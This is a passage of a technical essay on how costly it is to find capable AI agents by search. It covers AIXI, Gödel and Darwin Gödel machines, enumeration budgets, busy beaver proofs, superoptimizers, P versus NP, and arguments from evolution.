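Another objection is to AIXI itself and would apply even with unlimited computing time. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) replies that we care only about our own environment, and that an agent that already knew something about it, such as what a road is, would do better here.

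*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote, goes further and proves that every policy is Pareto optimal over the set of environments that AIXI considers. Even an agent that always turns left is optimal in this sense. To show otherwise, a rival would have to do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But if the rival ever turns right, it does worse in an environment that rewards turning left at that point and punishes turning right with permanently low reward.

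This removes one of the main reasons for calling AIXI the best possible agent. The guarantee for AIXItl still holds, because it compares estimates instead of counting environments, but those estimates depend on AIXI's weights. Changing the programming language changes the weights, and the 2015 paper gives examples of languages that make AIXI behave badly.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter replies that the theory turns a vague question about intelligence into one about computing time. He accepts that AIXItl could at best run on toy problems, and that removing the factor 2^l without losing generality will almost certainly be very hard. But he thinks a formal theory can be valuable even if nobody can run it, because people can derive practical methods from it by adding restrictions.

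That is a fair defence of AIXI as a theory, but it doesn't resolve the practical problem, since a searcher lacks the "mere" computing time required.

### The Gödel machine

AIXItl always uses the same method to search for proofs, even if it is slow. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that could replace any part of itself, including its proof search method.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, and the reward it should maximise. While the problem-solving program runs, the proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected reward than carrying on. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new code, which may overwrite any of the existing code.

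"Carrying on" includes the chance of finding an even better change later, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting for another change isn't worth the delay. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a change globally optimal. The claim is relative to the axioms and to the machine's initial way of searching for proofs.

The proof searcher uses universal search to run short programs that write proofs, instead of going through all proofs by length, so it can find a very long proof early if the proof has a regular pattern. But the search time still doubles with each additional bit of the proof-writing program, and the machine has to spend that time using its original searcher before it can install a better one.

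A Gödel machine must ignore every change that it can't prove is an improvement, even if the change would work. Engineers constantly make changes whose benefit they can't prove, by trying them and keeping those that work. Schmidhuber's defense, that "humans cannot do much either" when a change has no proof of its usefulness, is therefore unconvincing. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine remained out of reach until capable language models arrived, and the systems built on those models dropped the requirement for proof.

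### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with trials. They argue that for most changes to an AI system, nobody can prove in practice whether the change will help. A new tool for running tests, for example, may help an agent built on one language model and confuse an agent built on another.

The system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent examines the logs of its attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts the tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

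The language model's weights never change, so the system improves only the program around the model. The rule for choosing parents is also fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a later system called Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants.

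Zhang and colleagues ran their system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. The best agents had acquired more precise editing tools and made several attempts at each task before choosing one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

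In one comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon levelled off. In another, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have missed it.

Eighty candidates are a tiny fraction of the 2^l that a blind search would need. The system needed so few because the language model had already learned what sensible changes to a program look like, but it lost the guarantee. A higher score shows that an agent did better on some tasks, and the score is only as reliable as those tasks.

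SWE-bench Verified has turned out to be less reliable than it seemed in 2025. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had checked that its tasks were solvable, but noted that language models had probably seen it in training. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI confirmed that leading models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

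These defects don't by themselves explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same faulty tests. The last agent might still be better at retrieving solutions the model had memorized, which would raise its score on this benchmark but not on new problems.

Choosing the best of many agents by a noisy score also exaggerates the gain. On Polyglot, the winning agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full set, while the first agent solved about 14% of both.

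The best evidence of real improvement comes from tasks not used in the search. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first agent. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of the tasks compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

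## What enumeration costs in computing time

A search that tries strings from shortest to longest has to test 2ⁿ − 1 of them before it reaches the first n-bit program. Dividing the available computation by the amount each test takes gives the number of candidates the search can test, and so the longest program it can reach. If all the matter in the observable universe had worked as a computer since the big bang, the search would have reached programs of only about 46 bytes, less than a line of ordinary text.

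### How far a computing budget reaches

The largest known AI training run is a useful yardstick. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026.

The most generous budget comes from physics. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), starts from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics. It limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter within the distance that light could have travelled since the big bang. If ρ is the density of matter, c the speed of light and t the age of the universe, that matter has an energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by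 t gives the total:

operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

The table below assumes that a test takes either 10⁹ or 10²⁰ operations. The smaller figure covers the earlier example of 1,000 tasks of a million steps each. The larger one allows for an agent that starts out knowing little and has to learn during the test. Training Grok 4 took five million times as many operations as even the larger figure.

| Budget | Operations | Reach at 10⁹ per test | Reach at 10²⁰ per test |
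|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 58 bits | 22 bits |
| A run a million times larger | 5 × 10³² | 78 bits | 42 bits |
| Observable universe so far | 10¹²⁰ | 368 bits | 332 bits |

For the first entry, dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 10⁹ gives 5 × 10¹⁷ tests. There are about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ strings shorter than 58 bits and twice as many shorter than 59, so the budget runs out partway through the 58-bit programs.

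Errors in the budgets hardly matter, because doubling a budget extends the reach of the search by only one bit. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown by a factor of roughly five each year since 2020, which adds 2.3 bits a year. At that rate, reaching the second row would take almost nine years. Lloyd's total grows with the square of the universe's age, so waiting until the universe is ten times older would add fewer than 7 bits.

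The last row also overestimates the reach in one respect, because Lloyd counts elementary operations, such as flipping a single bit, and assumes that an ordinary computer performs about 10⁵ of them in each clock cycle. If each program step takes that many operations, the reach falls from 368 bits to 352. However, a quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm would need only about the square root of the number of tests, which would double the reach to about 92 bytes.

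A searcher can also save time by rejecting hopeless candidates early. If the average candidate failed after 1,000 operations, the first column would rise by 20 bits, to 78 bits for the training run and 388 for the universe. But an agent that has to learn performs badly at first, so a quick test would reject it along with the programs that never improve.

### How long the shortest capable agent might be

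Nobody has a reliable estimate of the length of the shortest capable agent, but ordinary programs give some sense of scale. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that searches for the shortest machine code for a given task. One task was to report whether a number is positive, negative or zero. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine code, produced 9 instructions occupying 18 bytes. The search found a version with 4 instructions, or 64 bits at the same two bytes each. Even for this task, testing every 64-bit string at 10⁹ operations per test would take more computation than the largest training run.

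With some help from the same search, Massalin also wrote a 500-byte version of printf, C's standard function for printing formatted text. That is almost eleven times the 46 bytes that enumeration could reach using the whole universe for computing, and printing text is much simpler than acting competently across many tasks.

A better notation would shorten these programs, because machine code wastes bits. Hutter notes that switching between universal languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, however long the described object is. For a 46-byte program, though, that constant can matter more than anything else. A language with a built-in command for training a neural network could express a learning agent in a few dozen characters. But someone would have to write that command first, and a search starting from a plain language would have to find the code for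 it.

An agent can hold its knowledge in its code, which makes it long but quick to test, or acquire it by learning, which makes it shorter but slower to test. Levin's measure of complexity, written Kt, puts both costs on one scale:

Kt = length in bits + log₂(running time in steps).

The Kt of a string is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that output the string. For an agent, the program that gives the smallest sum may therefore be a short one that trains the agent and prints the result. For a search, the running time also has to include the test.

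Universal search takes about 2^Kt steps to find a program, so a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ operations covers values of Kt up to about 88, and Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ covers values up to about 398. The table's two columns split the same total differently between the test and the program. With the smaller budget, a test of 10⁹ operations uses 30 of the 88 bits and leaves 58 for the program, while a test of 10²⁰ uses 66 and leaves 22.

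Kt includes only the logarithm of running time, so a long period of learning adds very little to it. Suppose one agent stores a million bits of facts and passes its test in 10⁹ steps, while another has a 10,000-bit program and learns the same facts in 10¹⁵ steps. The first has a Kt of about 1,000,030 and the second about 10,050. A program can run 10³⁰ times longer than another and still have a lower Kt if it is 100 bits shorter.

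This only works if the learner has something to learn from. If the test supplies the experience, for example through a large collection of text or a simulated world, the agent's program doesn't need to contain it. Otherwise, the program has to contain the experience or generate it, like a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Generating it is possible when the rules of the task are short, but a program can't produce facts about particular people, places or languages this way.

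Kt for a capable agent is computable in principle, unlike K, the length of the shortest program regardless of running time. Hutter explains that K can only be approximated from above. A searcher may keep finding shorter programs but can't in general be sure of having found the shortest, because an even shorter one may still be running and might eventually produce the agent. Kt also counts running time, so the searcher can rule out a program once it has run too long to beat the best one found.

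The general way to compute Kt exactly is to run the search. If Kt for a capable agent is above 398 bits, confirming this by exhaustion would take more operations than have occurred in the history of the universe. Any working system gives an upper bound on Kt, because its training code and training data together describe it. For today's systems, that bound is many orders of magnitude above 398 bits. Ruling out every program that a real computer could test would raise the lower bound only to a few dozen bits.

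The examples above suggest that a program of 46 bytes or less is unlikely to be able to learn language, planning and everything else a broad test requires. But nobody has proved that a capable agent must be longer. Very short programs can behave in complicated ways, and nobody has examined all of them.

### Listing proofs costs more than listing programs

A step-by-step proof that an agent passed its test is at least as long as the test run, so for a run of a billion steps the proof is more than a billion bits long. A search that lists proofs in order of length has to go through every shorter string before it reaches this one. That includes all 2^1,000,000,000 strings of exactly a billion bits, a number with about 300 million digits.

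Listing programs takes about 2^l × T steps for an l-bit program that takes T steps to test, so the search time grows in proportion to the length of the test. Listing direct proofs takes at least 2^T steps, and each additional step of the test doubles that minimum. For a 40-bit program that passes a 1,000-step test, finding the program takes about 10¹⁵ steps, while finding the direct proof that it passed takes at least 2^1,000, or about 10³⁰¹.

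Consider the doubling program from the section on Peano arithmetic. A proof that it turns 2 into 4 must contain 983 copies of S. Even if each symbol took only one bit and checking a proof took only one operation, Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole universe would be enough to check only the strings shorter than about 398 bits, so the enumeration would not reach this proof of a two-step computation.

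Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon called exhaustive proof search the "British Museum algorithm". They thought it about as sensible as putting monkeys at typewriters to reproduce the museum's books. The method starts with the axioms, derives everything that follows in one step, then in two, and so on until it reaches the theorem to be proved. With ten possible moves at each step, there would be 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps to check. Their program, the Logic Theorist, avoided this by working backwards from the theorem.

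Some proofs are much shorter than the runs they describe, because induction can deal with a whole loop at once. PA can prove that the doubling program, started with its counters at any pair (n, q), ends at (0, q + 2n). For n = 0, the program has already finished. If the claim holds for n, then one step takes the program from (n + 1, q) to (n, q + 2), and from there it ends at (0, q + 2 + 2n), as the claim requires for n + 1.

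This short argument covers every input. Applying it to the input 10¹² only requires a compact way to write that number in PA. A product of twelve tens takes fewer than 200 symbols, whereas the run itself takes 10¹² steps.

The shortcut depends on knowing what the loop does. Nobody knows a method that gives a much shorter proof for every program, and one simple formula is unlikely to describe the run of an agent that learns from a varied world. A searcher could look for short programs that write long proofs, as the Gödel machine does, but then it would be searching through programs again.

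### The fifth busy beaver number

Researchers have checked every program in some collections of very small programs. The most thorough case is the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The problem is to find the most steps a Turing machine with n states can take before it halts, if it starts on a tape of zeros and uses only the symbols 0 and 1. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps.

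In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that no five-state machine that halts runs longer, using Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

A five-state machine has ten entries in its table of rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry is either blank, which makes the machine halt, or an instruction to write 0 or 1, move left or right, and go to one of the five states. There are 20 possible instructions, so there are 21¹⁰, or 16,679,880,978,201, possible tables. Identifying one of them takes about 44 bits.

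Blanchard and colleagues avoided checking most of these tables by filling in entries only when the machine needed them. They began with an empty table and ran the machine until it reached a blank entry. Then they made a copy for each useful way of filling in that entry and ran the copies in turn. For example, a machine whose first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state will move right forever. It never uses the other nine entries, so this one case covers all 21⁹ tables (about 794 billion) with that first instruction. They also skipped machines that differed from another only in the names of their states.

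This left 181,385,789 machines, about one for every 92,000 original tables. For nearly all of them, general procedures called deciders established whether the machine halts. Most of the deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, contains no halting situation, and can't be left by following the machine's rules. A machine with such a set never halts.

The deciders failed on 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no computer could have simulated it that far. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq. Yet Coq checks the whole result in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, or roughly 10¹⁴ clock cycles. The proofs are much shorter than the runs they describe, but people found the hard ones by studying the machines. Enumerating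 all proofs by length would not have reached them.

### Why six states is so much harder

A six-state machine's transition table has 12 entries with 25 choices each, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible machines, or 56 bits. That is just within the 58 bits in the first row of the table above, so the computation used to train Grok 4 could run every six-state machine for a billion steps. The same pruning method reduces the number of machines to about 33 billion.

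A billion steps would have been enough to catch every five-state machine that halts, but it is far too few for six states. According to *BB(6)*, a page from bbchallenge, the online collaboration that solved the five-state problem, the current six-state record holder runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The notation 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, a tower of three tens. The bound for six states is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of the second tower is a tower of eight tens. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson describes the step from five states to six as the point where the numbers leave observable reality behind.

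Nobody can run such a machine to the end, so contributors use simulators that prove by induction what a repeated pattern of steps does and then skip the repetitions.

Other six-state machines are hard because they encode unsolved mathematical problems. The best-known is Antihydra, which in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down when the result isn't whole, to give 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts only if the sequence at some point contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. By a statistical argument, the chance of this is below 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it can't happen. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which has been unsolved for decades.

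Progress has still been fast. According to bbchallenge, the number of undecided six-state machines fell from 1,458,704 in May 2023 to 608 at the end of October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. AI systems helped with many of the recent proofs. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke, that nobody will ever prove the six-state value. Radó called the four-state problem "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963. Allen Brady, who later solved it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would prove the five-state value.

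*TMBR* (2026), bbchallenge's monthly research report, describes a much larger machine, with 372 states, that never halts, although Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove that it doesn't halt.

A search for an agent doesn't have to solve these problems, because it stops every candidate at a time limit. It also needs only one success, while a busy beaver proof has to deal with every machine. So the difficulty of the six-state problem is weak evidence of how hard it is to recognise a good agent, and the counts of machines are more relevant.

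Those counts suggest that pruning helps but still leaves long programs out of reach. It cut the five-state problem from 44 bits to about 27 and the six-state problem from 56 to about 35, roughly 37% each time. If the same proportion held for much longer programs, which two cases can't establish, a search using the whole universe as a computer could reach programs of about 74 bytes instead of 46. A search for an agent would probably allow less pruning, because an agent receives varied observations and so uses more of its rules than a machine that always starts on a tape of zeros.

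### Superoptimizers

Massalin's superoptimizer is closer to a search for a useful program. It takes a piece of machine code and tries every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, until it finds one that does the same job. If its test for equivalence is reliable, the result is the shortest version possible with the chosen set of instructions.

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer translated each candidate program into a logical formula and compared it with the formula for the original. It tested about 40 candidates a second and reached programs of 3 instructions. Massalin then switched to running each candidate on a few chosen inputs. For programs that find a number's sign, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly expose a program that always gives the same answer. The new version tested 50,000 candidates a second and produced programs of 12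 instructions in several hours. Passing these tests did not prove that a candidate was equivalent to the original, so Massalin checked the results by hand and had not found a wrong one.

A blind search could reach twelve instructions because the number of candidates was modest. At 50,000 tests a second, five hours is enough for about 900 million tests, or roughly 30 bits, which allows fewer than six choices per instruction. Massalin usually allowed only some of the processor's instructions, and the program skipped any sequence containing a part with a known shorter equivalent.

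Later programs with more choices per instruction didn't get as far. GNU gives a practical limit of about 5 instructions for its own superoptimizer. Its longest result had 7 instructions and took several weeks to find. Warren (2008) measured the growth with a similar program. Going from 3 instructions to 4 increased the search time from 0.33 seconds to 101 seconds, a factor of about 306. Warren expected a fifth instruction to multiply the time by about 350, to about 10 hours. At the same rate, a search with 6 instructions would take nearly five months, and one with 7 would take more than 130 years.

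Bansal and Aiken, in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006), used each enumeration to search for replacements for many pieces of code at once. They collected short instruction sequences from existing programs, ran each one on two random starting machine states, and stored the results in a table as its fingerprint. They then enumerated candidates and looked up each candidate's fingerprint in the table, so a single candidate could match any of the collected sequences. They checked the matches with a slower logical test.

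They also avoided testing sequences that differed only in their choice of registers, the processor's small storage slots. On a machine with eight registers, even a single instruction that copies one register to another has 56 such versions. The replacements they found made some heavily used pieces of code 1.7 to 10 times faster, even after a standard compiler had optimised the code. For fragments this short, exhaustive search can find improvements that experts have missed, and users can reuse the results without repeating the search.

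The longest program in Massalin's paper has 18 instructions and converts a number stored as eight decimal digits into binary. At fewer than six choices per instruction, one search for all 18 would have taken about 30,000 times as long as a search for 12, or well over a decade instead of several hours. Massalin instead divided the job into three parts by hand, so the superoptimizer could search for each part separately. Combining the digits into pairs took 6 instructions, combining the pairs into groups of four took 8, and joining the two groups took 4.

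## Whether a faster search must exist: complexity theory and evolution

Massalin could split the decimal conversion into three parts because a programmer can see how those parts fit together. Nobody knows how to split a capable agent this way. To avoid trying every program, a search must use some other feature of the problem that makes good programs easier to find, and researchers disagree about whether one exists.

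### The Library of Turing

*Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"; Husfeldt, 2015) reviews *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that AI far beyond human ability could destroy humanity. Husfeldt, a computer scientist, imagines a version of Borges's library whose books contain programs. The monster is a program far more intelligent than any person.

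Husfeldt accepts that some program solves problems much better than Einstein did. He assumes that minds are computations, so some program describes Einstein's brain. If no program were much better, evolution would have arrived at nearly the best possible problem solver within a few million generations, which he finds implausible. He also accepts that someone who checked every program would eventually find the better one. But a computer doing a billion operations a second since the big bang would not have checked every 13-character program, and even a program that prints "Hello, world!" has 23 characters.

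The argument also assumes that nobody knows a much better way to search. Husfeldt grants that evolution followed some trail through the library to the human brain, but he thinks we don't know how to recognise that trail or follow it efficiently. After decades of research, trying everything is still the best known method for many simple-looking problems, and he expects the same to be true of the search for the monster. So a person can believe that the monster exists without expecting anyone to find it. Husfeldt admits that he is betting on the difficulty of a problem he can't define.

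Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, replies that this would settle the matter only if the library had no structure, so that no search could improve on brute force. But programmers write useful programs, which they couldn't do in such a library, and evolution produced the human brain through small changes. Programmers can also make large, planned jumps that evolution can't. According to Häggström, the intelligent-design advocate William Dembski also had to assume there was no structure when he tried to prove that evolution is impossible.

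Häggström also points out that a human brain could be simulated without searching the library. Setting up the simulation would mostly consist of copying, so he expects the work to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the brain. Husfeldt replied in the comments that he claims neither that the work would grow exponentially nor that brain simulation is feasible.

Husfeldt thought machine learning was unlikely to lead to the monster. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by February 2026 such systems had solved more than half of ten research-level mathematics questions in a challenge called First Proof. His premise about hard problems draws on a large body of theory, so it needs separate discussion.

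### Gödel's letter

Gödel (1956), in the letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, asks how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. A machine can always do this by trying every string of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the best possible machine needs for the hardest formula. Gödel states that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and asks whether it might grow as slowly as kn or kn² for some constant k.

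For n = 1,000, n² is only a million. A machine that fast could replace all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, except for the choice of axioms. The mathematician would set n so high that a longer proof would be useless, and if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because limiting the length of proofs to n makes the search finite.

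Gödel thought such a machine was entirely possible. He knew of other problems where a method reduces N trials to about log N steps, and he wondered whether one also existed for testing whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena answered that question in 2002 with a test whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of digits.

Urquhart (2010) writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter came to light around 1989 and can be read as the first statement of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the open question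 is whether the two classes are the same.

A standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". There are 2ⁿ combinations of values, but checking one takes a single pass through the list. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Gödel's question about proofs of limited length is NP-complete too.

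### What P = NP would allow

If P = NP, a searcher could find an agent without testing the candidates one by one. Suppose the test lasts T steps and each program has exactly l bits. Whether any of these programs passes is then an NP question, because running the test checks a proposed program. The searcher could also use a fast algorithm for such questions to find the program one bit at a time. It would first ask whether some passing program begins with 0. If so, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. It would then find each remaining bit the same way, keeping the earlier bits fixed. A program of a million bits would need about a million questions instead of up to 2^1,000,000 tests.

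The number of steps would still depend on how long the test runs, because "polynomial" here means polynomial in T as well as l. Suppose the algorithm took T² steps per question. If the test took 10⁹ steps, a million questions would take about 10²⁴ steps, which is less than the computation used to train Grok 4. If the test took 10²⁰ steps, a single question would take 10⁴⁰. An algorithm that took T¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice, even though P would equal NP.

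If P = NP, universal search would solve every solvable 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, but its constant factor could still make it useless in practice.

Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Fortnow (2026) writes that researchers don't have a viable approach and that he expects no proof in his lifetime, by people or by AI. A proof would have to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that don't search at all. His deliberately silly example, for the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a network, computes the network's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise its connections) and looks for two at prime-numbered places that differ by more than 1/k. This algorithm doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it and infinitely many others. Turing's proof about machines that never stop also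 excluded infinitely many algorithms, but Fortnow notes that arguments of that type can't settle P versus NP.

Husfeldt also relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, so adding some fixed number of variables always doubles it. The hypothesis may be false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it by finding a subexponential algorithm. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic also announced a refutation.

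OpenAI's proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that no outside expert had validated the proof when OpenAI announced it. A group led by two originators of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, together with Ryan Williams of MIT, agreed to review it.

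A correct refutation would remove one of Husfeldt's two supports, but it wouldn't show that P = NP or make exhaustive search practical. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is subexponential. For n = 10,000 it needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far fewer than 2^10,000 but still too many to run.

### Hard problems and particular agents

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that a capable agent is hard to find. It would mean that no single algorithm quickly solves every 3-SAT problem, however large, but it would leave open how many of them a good algorithm solves quickly. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes an interview in which Williams says that people solve such problems "all the time in practice", for instance to verify designs, although the worst cases remain out of reach.

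Someone searching for an agent needs only one of the many programs that would pass a single test. Complexity classes don't apply to a single question like this, because any one question has a trivially fast algorithm that just prints the answer, and the difficulty is finding out which answer to print.

*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* argues that discovering proofs will stay difficult for machines. It explicitly approximates the difficulty of finding particular proofs by the complexity of deciding, in general, whether a statement follows from given axioms. This approximation is the argument's weak point, because mathematicians look for proofs of statements that interest them, and these may be much easier than the worst cases of the same length. Fortnow thinks that AI already provides most of the practical benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while encryption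 remains unbroken.

Those codes suggest that some searches have no shortcut. A cipher can turn a secret 128-bit key into a long stream of random-looking bits. The program that produces the stream is short and fast, but someone who sees only the stream has no known way of finding the key that is much better than trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Even a key with 127 correct bits produces a stream that matches no better than one from any other wrong key. So a search can be infeasible even when the test is quick to run and a short program can pass it. If the search for capable agents were like this, Husfeldt would be right.

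### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, no search beats blind enumeration on average across all possible problems. Suppose there are three candidates and each one either passes or fails, which makes eight possible problems. A searcher who tries the candidates in any fixed order succeeds on the first try in four of the problems, on the second in two and on the third in one, and in the remaining problem no candidate passes.

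Any other order gives the same counts, and so does any rule for choosing the next candidate based on earlier results. When candidate 1 fails, candidates 2 and 3 still each pass in half of the four remaining problems, so the failure gives no information about them. The theorem extends this to any finite number of candidates and any range of scores, so all methods that never repeat a candidate perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

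There are 1,048,576 programs of 20 bits, so each problem can be written as a string of 1,048,576 bits recording which programs pass. The theorem's average gives all 2^1,048,576 such strings equal weight, and almost all of them have no pattern. A test that somebody has written down produces one of the rare strings with a short description. The cipher shows that a short description doesn't guarantee an easy search, but the theorem no longer applies once some problems are more likely than others.

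In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, Aaronson criticises the AI researcher François Chollet for using the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Aaronson calls the theorem trivial because it only rules out beating brute force on random problems, and he doubts that it is useful for understanding the limits of AI. Chollet also argued, for instance, that most intelligence resides in culture rather than in individuals. Aaronson finds some of these other criticisms valuable but thinks they come nowhere near proving impossibility. He considers Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side just as unwarranted.

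### Whether evolution was lucky

Häggström's best evidence that the library has structure is that evolution found the human brain. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests this may have been luck. She conjectures that the time needed to find the best-scoring agent grows exponentially with the length of the program. One of her reasons, which she calls vague, is that an agent able to solve every kind of problem would be a "magic wand", and mathematics seems to rule out such things, such as an algorithm that decides every mathematical question.

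If the conjecture is right, we need to explain how evolution produced human intelligence. Kosoy proposes that human intelligence has an easy part, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard part that appeared by extraordinary luck. Suppose the hard part needed 200 bits that were useless until all of them were right. A random change to those bits would succeed about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. In an infinite universe this still happens somewhere, and observers exist only in the places where it does. Engineers couldn't rely on such luck, so Kosoy concludes that they would have to copy the hard part from the human brain.

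Commenters on the post objected that an engineer needs only a good agent, not the best one of a given length, and that even NP-complete problems often have good approximate solutions that are easy to find. Kosoy accepted that human-level ability might be feasible even if the general problem is exponential. Another commenter noted that computers at the time did well at chess and logistics, which apes can't do, but were poor at vision and movement, which apes and wolves manage easily. This suggested that the hard part of intelligence came before apes.

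How much we can infer from evolution's success also depends on how to reason about our own existence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines this selection effect. Suppose intelligence evolves either on one suitable planet in ten or on one in 10¹², and the universe is so large that it appears somewhere in both cases. In either case, every intelligent being would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet, so our finding this may not be the overwhelming evidence for the first possibility that it seems to be.

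Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who exist. All of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence doesn't favour either possibility. Under the self-indication assumption, people reason as if they were drawn from all possible observers, so a possibility with more observers becomes more likely. The first possibility has 10¹¹ times as many observers, so our existence favours it by that factor. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right. After reading the paper, Kosoy called her own treatment of the selection effect naive, but she rejected both assumptions in favour of a different approach and kept her conclusion.

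Some evidence from biology holds under either assumption. We could not have observed a planet where our own ancestors stayed simple, but we could easily have observed one where octopuses and crows did. Yet both became good at solving problems, although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Any very lucky step therefore probably came either before those lines separated or late in our own. A commenter on Kosoy's post draws a similar conclusion from dolphins, octopuses and birds. Luck may still have played a part, since human language and mathematics have appeared only once.

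### The computation needed to repeat evolution

If evolution didn't need much luck, an engineer with enough computing power could repeat it on a computer. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation this would take by adding up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. The total was about 10⁴¹ operations, which is 2 × 10¹⁴ times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. If the computation used in training runs continued to grow fivefold every year, it would reach that total in about 20 years.

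A blind search that had 10⁴¹ operations and spent 10⁹ on each test would reach programs of about 106 bits, or 13 bytes. Evolution produced brains using a comparable amount of computation. Unless its success was mostly luck, it must have used its trials far more efficiently than enumeration does.

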